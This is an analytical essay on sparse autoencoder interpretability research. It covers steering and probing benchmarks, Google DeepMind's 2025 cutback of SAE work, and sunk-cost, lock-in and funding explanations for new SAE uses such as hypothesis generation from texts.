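Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to the model's input, others mainly affect its output, and few do both. To find latents that affect output, Arad and colleagues gave Gemma a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), amplified one latent, and measured how much more likely the words associated with that latent became. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data.

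They dropped latents with a low output score and ran AxBench's steering test again on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. At layer 31, however, most of the gain was there before they filtered, so it must have come from other differences in how the two teams steered. Filtering also drops the concepts whose latents score badly, so the filtered averages cover only the remaining concepts, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500.

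*From Input to Output* (2026) deals with this problem by plotting the average steering score against the share of concepts kept. On 500 concepts for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, its filter did 30.5% better than filtering by output score and 23.2% better than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, filtering by output score was slightly worse than not filtering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed the SAEs' poor results to the latents' labels. They claim in the subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag and quiet in the rest. They kept the 50 best matches and steered Gemma 2 9B with them. The SAEs scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, but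 they still trailed prompting.

Some Gemma Scope latents therefore steer far better than the average that Wu and colleagues measured. But Jørgensen and Hansen picked topics for which the SAE already had a good latent, and someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find one. They also compared their scores with a LoRA result for different concepts. Prompting also did better on their tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler. Their matching needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to do without. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" to the model, and expect it to be more useful to researchers checking whether a label is right than in products.

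### Cheap tests and shared equipment

Supporters and critics of SAEs worked with the same files:

| Study | Language models | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, with and without extra training on chat |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, SAEBench's own |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma Scope |
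| Arad and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma Scope |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope |

Wu and colleagues say they preferred models that already had SAEs to reduce training costs. Kantamneni and colleagues did their study within MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their experiment for most forums on one server within 24 hours. None of them had to store 20 pebibytes of activations first. Without a public suite, the critics would have had to train their own SAEs, and anyone who disliked the results could have blamed poor training.

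Google DeepMind's investment in Gemma Scope therefore made it easier to find out where SAEs fell short. Past investment might still protect a method, for example by making people reluctant to believe bad results.

A flaw peculiar to Gemma Scope could distort every study that uses it. The suite's training data lacked real conversations, which hurt the SAEs in Google DeepMind's study, and poor labels on Neuronpedia hurt them in AxBench. The probing results were repeated on Llama Scope, which makes such a flaw a less likely explanation for them. AxBench's steering results have not been checked on a second suite.

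*SAEBench* (2025) gave researchers shared tests as well as shared SAEs. Its eight kinds of measurement include sparse probing, how well a language model can explain the latents, and unlearning, or making a model lose particular knowledge. SAEBench's developers adapted the unlearning test from an earlier experiment, in which SAEs were less effective than existing methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model. Neuronpedia hosts a browser for the results. The SAEBench project also trained SAEs of several designs, which Kantamneni and colleagues used in their comparison of eight designs.

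SAEBench mainly compares one SAE with another, which helps people who have already decided to improve SAEs. AxBench compares SAEs with other methods, so it can give a researcher a reason to use something else.

### The decision to cut back

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but said these alone would not have made them change direction. As further reasons, they cited the MIT and Stanford studies, the failed attempt at unlearning, and defects in the SAEs themselves. Most of the successes they knew of with clear baseline comparisons were in "somewhat niche or contrived settings", such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

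They speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs. They thought so much work on SAEs had made sense mainly because SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability. That now looked unlikely, so they thought the field should put less into them. This reasoning ignores what people had already spent, as textbooks recommend for sunk costs.

The team said SAEs would remain "a tool in our toolkit", and it was especially hopeful about using them to investigate puzzling behaviour in models. It advised other researchers to stop pursuing small improvements in how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations and to study why SAEs fail on practical tasks. It chose to work next on comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

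Smith and colleagues also wrote of their search for practical tasks that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". They were explaining why a single success or failure is hard to interpret, since a success may be a lucky choice of task and a failure may mean only that the task suited SAEs badly. The remark shows that they started with the method and looked for problems to fit it, but not that they did so because of the cost of building Gemma Scope.

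### What the results were evidence of

The decision set off an argument on the social network X. Neel Nanda, who led the work, said that people had hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought of, represent them crisply, and ideally split a model's activations into a complete set of concepts. He still thought the first hope was promising and said his team had tested the other two.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed that sparse probing tests those claims. He argued that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier using a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He had never seen strong reasons to expect this, and he thought researchers had shown bad judgement in choosing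 practical tasks for interpretability.

Smith and colleagues conceded part of this in the post, writing that they had become "a lot more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes".

Nanda replied that the probing study alone had not changed his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many defects, and the few successes seemed contrived or were "just in the domain of discovery". He thought good uses would be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. He also maintained that detecting harmful intent is a job people care about, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

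Marks has the stronger argument about the probing study, because the result cannot distinguish a bad SAE from a concept that no SAE would isolate. But his objection does not explain the latent that recognised living rooms only in English, which is a failure to represent a concept crisply. The dispute makes no difference to someone who needs to detect harmful requests, since the linear probe is the better tool either way. It matters more to someone deciding whether to look for other uses for SAEs.

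In his next reply, Marks accepted that missing concepts and poor copies of the activations were evidence against SAEs. But he argued that when a simpler method wins without using the model's internal concepts, interpretability in general is less necessary than people thought, and the blame should not fall entirely on SAEs. He counted a linear probe as such a method when people use it only to classify. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind authors, agreed with most of this and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He still thought SAEs were "underperforming relative to investment from the field".

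In the comments under the post, Marks said he was happy to treat SAEs as a fancy way of grouping data with some connection to a model's workings. People who had wanted a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably did have to revise their views substantially. He put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the value lay in overseeing a model's reasoning when nobody has the data to isolate the part that matters.

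His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and learns to rely on their gender. He and his colleagues had found the SAE latents that responded to gender and removed them, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Others later showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that removing latents would work on harder problems, but he still thought it could solve a kind of problem that almost no other method could.

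## How tools that already exist can lead to new uses for a method

In his exchange with Marks, Neel Nanda agreed that researchers could choose much better tasks for interpretability and asked for suggestions. People who propose a new use for SAEs after a disappointment may have very different reasons. Trying the new use may take little work because somebody else has already trained the SAEs. If they helped build a suite, they may want to show that the effort was worthwhile, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. They may stay with SAEs because everyone's tools and skills fit SAEs, which economists call lock-in. Or they may run a website or hold a grant that depends on people continuing to use the tools.

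All four routes can lead to the same kind of paper, so telling them apart requires looking at who proposes a use, on which models, and when they give up on it.

| Route | Why people propose new uses | What to expect if it is at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trial | Trying costs little once a suite exists | Many small projects, often by outsiders, on models that have suites; people drop uses that fail fair tests | Groups pay for new suites to pursue unpromising uses, or carry on after fair tests fail |
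| Escalation of commitment | Builders want to justify what they spent | Builders hold on longer than newcomers, especially after bad results | Builders publish the bad results and move on; people who spent nothing are just as keen |
| Lock-in | Tools, skills and comparisons all fit the old method | Groups stay although they think another method is better, and switch once someone publishes tools for it | Groups leave before such tools exist, or stay long after |
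| Upkeep and funding | Salaries, servers or a company's standing depend on continued use | New uses appear in grant applications and announcements; platforms host whatever attracts users | Most proposals come from people with no stake in a platform or grant |

### Cheap trials

An invented example, in arbitrary units, shows why an unlikely idea can be worth trying. A suite cost 100 to train, and nobody can get the 100 back. A group thinks of a new use for it. Trying the idea would cost 5, and there is a 20% chance that the result is worth 40. The expected net gain is

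$$0.20 \times 40 - 5 = 3$$

The group should therefore try, although it will probably fail. The 100 does not enter the calculation.

If other people's tests lower the chance of success to 10%, the expected gain falls to −1 and the group should drop the idea. The break-even chance is 5/40, or 12.5%. People who try new uses only because it takes little extra work will stop below that point, however much went into building the suite.

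Trials that take little effort also produce successes that look more impressive than they are. If ten groups each try a use with a 20% chance of success, two will succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the groups that fail publish nothing, readers see only the successes.

A finished suite takes little work to adapt as well as to use. Smith and colleagues wanted SAEs better suited to conversations, so they trained some from scratch on chat data and gave the existing Gemma Scope SAEs a little further training on similar data. They found no significant difference between the two on their probing task, and recommend giving existing SAEs further training as the default.

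The saving applies only to models that already have a suite. Someone who wants SAEs for a new family of models still has to pay to train them. Smith and colleagues raised this problem when they cut back their own SAE research. They asked whether there were much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality, or whether other methods of grouping activations would have similar effects. They thought it might be worth giving up some quality to lower "the major up front cost of SAE training" for researchers who no longer expected to find a model's true concepts and only wanted a useful tool.

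A commenter under their post, writing as a member of the team, doubted even the uses that seemed to suit SAEs best. SAEs might help researchers form hypotheses about why a model behaves as it does, but the commenter thought it unclear whether they did this better than techniques that need no large up-front investment, or than black-box techniques, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. The commenter thought that once a researcher had a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples would probably give better results.

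These people had already invested in one suite, and they hesitated over the resources another would take, as someone who ignores sunk costs would. If most of the new uses arose because trying them takes few resources, they should cluster on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and interest should fade as the two models age.

### Experiments on escalation

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play the part of someone making investments for a company. Some chose the first investment themselves, while others took over after someone else had chosen. They learned whether it had succeeded or failed and then decided how much more money to commit. Students who had made the first choice committed more than those who hadn't, but only when that choice had failed. Staw thought they were trying to justify themselves, since putting in more money makes the original decision look sensible.

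*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports several experiments on money already spent. In one, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 ticket for a ski trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and the students could not return or sell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

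Another experiment used real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay $15, $13 or $8. The researchers left out six people who had come as couples and counted the tickets the others used.

| Price paid | People | Tickets used per person, first five plays | Tickets used per person, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
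| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price went more often for about six months, and then the difference disappeared. This is fairly weak evidence. Over the whole season, price had no statistically significant effect, and the difference in the first half was significant only in a test that assumed its direction in advance. People who paid $13 used barely more tickets than those who paid $8, though their sunk cost was over 60% higher.

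The largest effect came from a scenario in which students played an airline president who had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival firm began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. When the same plane was only an employee's suggestion and would cost $1 million to develop, 10 of 60 said they would fund it. Students in the first group may also have wanted to finish something that was nearly done, so sunk cost may not account for the whole difference.

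Arkes and Blumer then asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those who had already invested and 34% among those who had not. A researcher who has put years into SAEs may therefore sincerely expect more of them than an outsider would, and that optimism does not rule out escalation.

Students who had taken economics courses showed the sunk cost effect as strongly as anyone else. Arkes and Blumer found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens it. If that is right, the gap between builders and newcomers may be smaller than Staw's experiment suggests.

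### Replications and company takeovers

Later attempts to repeat this work have had uneven results. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two on its page for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A 2021 attempt with 365 participants found no escalation, and people invested more in the more promising projects. A 2022 attempt had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* covers a later paper by Arkes on people's reluctance to appear wasteful, and two of its three studies replicated.

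The sunk cost effect can even reverse when real money is at stake. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, paid participants according to their choices and found that those who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue. When they used hypothetical scenarios, they found the usual bias. Most of the classic evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, so it probably overstates the bias people show with their own money.

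*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) provides stronger evidence from company takeovers. In some deals, the buyer promises a fixed number of its own shares. A million shares at $50 each cost the buyer $50 million, but if the stock market lifts the share price to $55 before the deal closes, the buyer pays $55 million for the same business. The increase is mostly luck. Buyers at the 75th percentile of these cost changes sold off the acquired business at a rate 8% to 9% lower than buyers at the 25th percentile.

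Knowledge @ Wharton's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* describes a study of 558 acquisitions made between 1980 and 2016. The sunk-cost effect did not appear in deals with a fixed dollar price, which makes other explanations less likely. It was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in office, as one would expect if people escalate their commitment to investments they made themselves.

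*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay on gwern.net, offers a way to reconcile these results. It argues that the convincing cases of sunk-cost bias come from large organisations, and that people are more likely to honour sunk costs when someone else pays. Executives spend shareholders' money and have to answer for it, while participants in experiments decide about small sums of their own.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team resembled the executive more than the participant, since it had used the company's computing power on a public project. Yet it published a post reporting the suite's failure on harmful requests and cut back its SAE work. A moderator of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, featured the post and praised the team for reporting negative results and explaining its change of direction. Researchers have less need to escalate their commitment when they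 can earn credit by admitting a failure.

Some optimism about SAEs also comes from people with little invested in them. agarriga writes that he missed the excitement of 2024 and that SAEs did not help at all in his own research. He still calls them humanity's best attempt so far at separating the concepts a language model uses, and he proposes new ways to train them. Without appealing to past investment, he argues that SAEs already work fairly well, since a good portion of the concepts they find can be interpreted, and that better versions could do much more.

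Escalation remains possible among other builders and among researchers who spent years learning the method. A common remedy is to have someone else judge a project. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving different people responsibility for the first decision and for later ones. Publishing a suite does something similar because it lets anyone judge the tools. The MIT and Stanford teams that tested Gemma Scope had no part in deciding to build it.

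### When past spending is a good reason to continue

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that in many real situations it is rational to consider past spending, because it carries information, affects reputation, or leaves less time and money for anything else. In the simple textbook case, where none of these apply, a sunk cost should make no difference.

The argument from information depends on whether the chance of finishing goes up or down as people spend more. Three everyday cases illustrate this.

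- A person with ten keys, one of which opens a door, has tried seven without success. The chance that the next key works has risen from one in ten to one in three, so the earlier effort is a reason to continue.
- Someone rolling a die for a six has failed seven times. The chance on the next roll is still one in six, so the earlier rolls should make no difference.
- Someone looking for a lost wallet has checked the seven likeliest places. The remaining places were always less likely, so the long search is a reason to give up.

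McAfee and his co-authors conclude that past investment is irrelevant only when the chance of success stays exactly constant, as with the die. Research on SAEs could be like the keys or like the wallet. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found no significant improvement at probing over 14 months, which favours the wallet. But they tested only probing, and the most likely places to find a different kind of use may be elsewhere.

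An investor who has forgotten why a project once seemed promising can also learn from past spending. In the model in *Mnemonomics*, the amount already spent is evidence of the original forecast, so a rational investor should use it. A student who finds Gemma Scope online might similarly reason that a leading laboratory would not have spent so much on a worthless method. That inference was reasonable in 2024, but from March 2025 the student could read the team's own revised opinion, which is much better evidence.

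Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, describe a manager who buys expensive production equipment and soon learns of other equipment that would do the same work more cheaply. The manager refuses to switch, saying that this would waste the investment already made. They explain his refusal as a way to protect his reputation, since switching would reveal that he had chosen badly. Refusing is sensible for him but costs his employer money.

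Limited time matters most to people early in their careers. A student with six months left on a fellowship who already knows SAE software might do better work with SAEs than with a superior method that takes four months to learn. To an outsider, this choice looks the same as loyalty to a failed method.

### Lock-in without a mistake

The economist W. Brian Arthur published an influential model of lock-in in 1989. People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but both become more useful as more people adopt them. Take someone who would choose B if there were no other users. Let b be the value of B to this person, a the lower value of A, and s the value that each earlier user adds. The person will choose A anyway once A's lead in users is large enough:

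$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b - a}{s}$$

If B is worth 10, A is worth 6 and each earlier user adds 0.5, the threshold is a lead of 8 users for A. Beyond that lead, everyone chooses A, and the lead can only grow. The order in which people happen to arrive can decide which technology reaches its threshold first, so a field may settle on the one that would have been worse in the long run, even though nobody in the model makes a mistake.

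In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks are one of her examples. Researchers had most of the key ideas behind them decades before chips made for video games turned out to run these networks well.

SAEs had many of the features that make a technology more useful as it spreads. By 2025 a new user had free SAE suites, a software library, dashboards with explanations, published results to compare with, and people to learn from. agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he mentored. A group with these resources may begin with questions it can answer with these tools, such as what a layer of Gemma 2 represents, and neglect questions about models that have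 no suite.

Suppose the invented example includes a rival method that also costs 5 to try, but has a 35% chance of producing a result worth 40. Its expected gain is 14 − 5 = 9, compared with 3 for the old method. However, nobody has built tools for the rival, and building them would cost 8.

| What one group does | Expected value of the result | Cost of the project | Cost of tools | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
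| Uses the old method with the free suite | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses the rival method and builds the tools alone | 14 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Uses the rival method with tools that others published | 14 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

A group working alone would gain 3 from the old method and 1 from the new one, so it stays with the old. Ten groups that do this gain 30 in total. If they all switched and shared one set of new tools, they would gain 10 × 9 − 8 = 82. The field is therefore 52 worse off, even though each group ignored the 100 spent on the old suite, as textbooks recommend.

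Two groups could escape this situation by splitting the cost of the tools, which would leave each with a gain of 5. But a group that expects others to pay does better by waiting, since it would gain 9 without paying. Every group can reason this way, so no one may ever build the tools.

The old suite helped cause the lock-in. Without it, each group would choose between gaining 1 by building tools for the rival and gaining nothing. Some group might then build the tools and publish them, and the other nine would gain 9 each. The free suite raised what every group could get on its own to 3, so no group had a reason to go first. Public tools can therefore cause lock-in, but a free suite for the rival would end it.

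The result depends on the numbers. If the rival's tools cost less than 6, a group working alone would gain more than 3 and switch without help.

The example also shows how to tell lock-in from escalation. Once somebody has published tools for the rival method, a group compares 9 with 3 and should switch. If it keeps the old method because it has already invested so much in it, it is making the mistake Arkes and Blumer studied. Learning the new tools takes time, though, so a short delay is only weak evidence of this mistake.

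A linear probe doesn't need a suite of shared tools, and Wu and colleagues produced the training examples for one concept for less than a cent. Lock-in therefore cannot explain why anyone would choose an SAE over a probe to detect harmful requests. It could explain why people stay with SAEs instead of moving to a method that needs large new tools, though not everyone has stayed. agarriga reports that Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began to decompose models' weights instead of their activations.

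### Upkeep and funding

A suite of sparse autoencoders needs little upkeep, but a website needs engineers and machines every month. Those costs are not sunk, because they have yet to be paid. People who depend on funding for them have a reason to look for new uses apart from any wish to justify past spending.

The two motives mix easily in public projects. Arkes and Blumer quote two American senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion, by arguing that stopping would waste the money. The senators may have had other motives, as Arkes and Blumer acknowledge, but they chose the sunk cost as their public argument. Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents could challenge the licences, because nobody would stop the plants once money had been spent on them.

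*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* makes a similar argument about Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding although they expected it to lose money. The country bore the loss, while the politicians and officials who ran the project did not, and at each stage it suited them to continue. People who talk about wasted money may therefore have future income at stake. The essay cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that escalation had several causes, including such conflicts between an organisation and its staff.

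Neuronpedia is the clearest case in interpretability, because it has monthly server bills and its funders may reasonably ask who uses it. But Neuronpedia depends more on having users than on SAEs. Lin had already switched from crowdsourced explanations of neurons to SAEs when more researchers wanted them, and the same incentive would lead him to host a different method if users moved again. Upkeep gives a platform a reason to host more methods, but it gives a group that knows only SAEs a reason to find new uses for them, because a grant application is more convincing if the applicants have experience with the method they propose.

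A company may also benefit when researchers study its models. Gemma Scope gave researchers a reason to choose Gemma 2 over a competitor's model. This may have influenced Google, but that is a guess. Lieberum and colleagues say they hoped to make ambitious safety and interpretability research easier for others.

### Why shared tools are worth having, and why too few get built

The risk of lock-in has to be weighed against the large benefits of shared tools. One group can use a suite without leaving less for others, so the cost per user falls as more groups use it. If ten groups in the invented example each built the rival's tools, they would spend 80 in total, 72 more than if they shared one copy.

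Small groups gain the most when the files are free, because they can choose which ideas to test on merit, even without a large computing budget.

Shared tools also make results comparable. When Arad and colleagues challenged the steering results of Wu and colleagues, both teams used Gemma Scope, so the debate could focus on how to choose latents.

Private funders will usually pay for too few such tools. In the example, the rival's tools would raise each group's gain from 3 to 9, so they are worth 6 to each group and 60 to all ten. They cost 8, so a group that counts only its own benefit won't pay for them, although the field would gain more than seven times the cost. A charity or company that cares about only part of the field's work will make a similar calculation, and each funder may hope that another will pay.

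The builder could charge for access instead. At a price of 5, all ten groups would pay and the builder would collect 50. But a small group that valued the tools at only 2 would stay away, even though giving it access would cost nothing. Charging also makes it harder for critics to check the tools. And it is even harder to find a private investor because someone has to pay the 8 before anyone knows whether the method works.

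Large laboratories are a partial exception because they want the tools for their own research. Once a laboratory has trained a suite of tools for its own use, publishing it costs little more. Outsiders therefore get tools for the methods that laboratories favour. A laboratory that publishes only what it has built for itself will probably stop publishing tools for a method when it loses interest in that method, even if outsiders still want to use it.

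Government grants and charities can fill some of the gap, as the Long-Term Future Fund did when it paid for a year of Neuronpedia. But funders have to choose a method, and their choice makes that method cheaper for everyone, so a bad choice can draw ten groups into a worse line of research at once. Cheaper techniques of the kind Smith and colleagues asked about would reduce that risk, because a group that can afford its own tools does not have to follow a funder's choice.

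## The new uses proposed in 2025

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team asked whether there were much cheaper ways to train SAEs. A group from Berkeley and Cornell had already found one for its own purposes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on collections of headlines, restaurant reviews and political speeches. They wanted to know what makes a headline popular or a speech sound Republican, and they did not need a suite of SAEs for that.

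Researchers proposed other uses for SAEs and transcoders in 2025, including finding flaws in datasets, uncovering a model's hidden objective and tracing how a model reaches an answer. Only some of these uses relied on public SAEs or transcoders.

### Hypotheses from a pile of texts

HypotheSAEs, the method of Movva and colleagues, generates hypotheses from a collection of texts that each have an outcome, such as a headline's click rate. In a conventional study, researchers start with their own hypothesis, for instance that negative words attract clicks, and test it. HypotheSAEs has three steps.

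1. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, converts each headline into 1,536 numbers. The researchers train an SAE on these lists, so that each latent tends to respond to one concept in the headlines.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents. It includes a penalty that pushes most latents out of the prediction, and the researchers adjust the penalty until they have the number of latents they want.
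3. GPT-4o compares texts that activate a remaining latent strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. One description was "mentions being surprised or shocked". The hypothesis is that headlines of this kind get more clicks.

The regression uses the latent, but the researcher ends up with the description, and the two may not match. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much a mismatch can matter. Let Y be the outcome, a number from 0 to 1. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active in a text and 0 when it isn't, and let Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the description. The separation score of Z is the gap in the average outcome:

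$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

The description has a score of its own, S(Ẑ), and the two scores obey

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall},\ \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\ \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Recall is the share of the latent's activating texts that fit the description, and precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent.

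Suppose a latent is active in 20% of headlines. Those headlines beat a rival headline 70% of the time, and the rest do so 45% of the time, so S(Z) is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. If recall and precision are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the description must separate good headlines from bad ones by at least 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. If both are 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.375, which is more than S(Z), so there is no guaranteed minimum.

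Bad labels had hurt the SAEs' performance in AxBench, so they were a risk here too. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write several descriptions of each latent, used a smaller model to check them against 200 texts, and kept the best one for each.

The researchers tested HypotheSAEs on three real datasets. The first was headlines from Upworthy, a website that showed each visitor one of two versions at random. The second was Yelp reviews with their star ratings, and the third was speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, labeled with the speaker's party. HypotheSAEs produced 60 hypotheses, of which 45 were statistically significant. None of the three rival methods produced more than 24 significant ones. HypotheSAEs was also over ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

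The SAE itself seems to account for some of this success. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE-based hypotheses also outperformed those they got by selecting directly from the embeddings, and that human raters found the SAE-based ones more helpful.

A significant hypothesis is still only a correlation. Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to visitors, but its writers chose which headlines mentioned surprise, and those headlines may have differed in other ways too. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this problem in the second step by letting the regression account for other characteristics that the researcher names. Someone studying the speeches could then look for concepts that separate the parties among speakers from similar states.

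Movva and colleagues' largest collection had 200,000 training texts, each represented by one list of numbers. Each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on at least 4 billion such lists, one per token, or 20,000 times as many. Because Movva and colleagues trained their own SAEs, the public suites contributed nothing directly to the best-known new use of 2025. Its closest predecessor is *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trained SAEs on the embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts.

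### Reading documents with somebody else's SAE

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used an existing SAE, which the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team ran each document through Llama and recorded the highest value each latent reached in the text. The result works like a set of 65,536 tags for each document. Goodfire had labelled 61,521 of the latents, and the team reused these labels, though it relabelled some latents where accuracy mattered.

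To compare two collections, the researchers count how often each tag appears in each collection and look at the largest differences. They compared chatbots this way, using their answers to the same questions. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, clarified ambiguous questions more often than any of nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points. The researchers also found maths prompts in an unusual format in the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. The answers to these prompts contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", and Tulu 3 had learned to produce the phrase when given a prompt in that format.

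The rival method was to have a language model read the answers in pairs, list the differences and summarise them. By Jiang and colleagues' count, this cost two to eight times as much as using the SAE. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post about the project, gives the number of tokens:

| Comparison | With the SAE | With a language model alone |
|---|---|---|
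| One model with another | 0.7 million | 3.3 million |
| Three leading models, each with the others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million |

The saving is larger in the second row because the tags for a set of answers can be reused in later comparisons, while the language model has to reread the answers every time. The counts rightly exclude training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done.

The SAE was also more reliable than the language model at finding odd patterns. The team hid ten unusual texts, such as Croatian passages full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the patterns, but the language model found them inconsistently when the team reshuffled the texts. Both the SAE and ordinary embeddings did badly at grouping tweets by sentiment or emotion. The team built the rival methods itself, following earlier work, so someone else might build better ones.

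Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda supervised the project. Both had worked on Gemma Scope and signed the March post announcing cutbacks to SAE research. They could have used Gemma Scope to justify their own suite, but they used another company's SAE for a larger model. They may still have been fond of SAEs in general, and their skills suited the project.

A suite also goes out of date more slowly when people use it this way. Understanding a new model requires SAEs for that model, but people can study a new model's answers with an old model and its SAEs. Smith and colleagues had noticed this in March, when they suggested using Gemma 2 and its SAEs to look for problems in a dataset before training something on a larger model. Interest in Gemma Scope could therefore outlast interest in Gemma 2, at least among people who study texts.

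A ready-made SAE also has a statistical advantage. If a researcher forms hypotheses from a set of speeches and tests them on the same speeches, chance patterns will look like discoveries. Movva and colleagues avoided this by testing on texts they had set aside. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a framework for social scientists, treats the SAE's original training on outside text as the stage that generates the hypotheses, so the candidates are fixed before the researcher opens the speeches. Testing thousands of candidates at once still requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

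### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

The five researchers behind HypotheSAEs turned their experience into a general argument in June 2025. Peng and colleagues divide the tasks people had tried with SAEs by whether the concept is something the researcher puts in or something the researcher gets out:

| Task | What the researcher starts with | What the researcher wants | How SAEs did |
|---|---|---|---|
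| Detection | A concept, such as basketball players | Texts that contain it | Worse than simple methods |
| Steering | A concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge | Answers that mention it | Worse than prompting and fine-tuning |
| Unlearning | A topic, such as biological weapons | A model without the knowledge | Worse than existing methods |
| Hypothesis generation | An outcome, such as clicks | Concepts that predict it | Better than three rival methods |
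| Tracing a computation | A task, such as addition | Concepts the model uses | Experiments on the model supported the findings |

A concept is "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer in advance. The concept itself can be familiar, since everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that surprise is the concept that predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. SAEs lose information, so a probe on the original activations has an advantage. For steering, developers have already trained language models to follow instructions, and mentioning a bridge is an easy instruction. Neither probes nor prompts can produce a list of candidate concepts when researchers don't know which concepts to look for.

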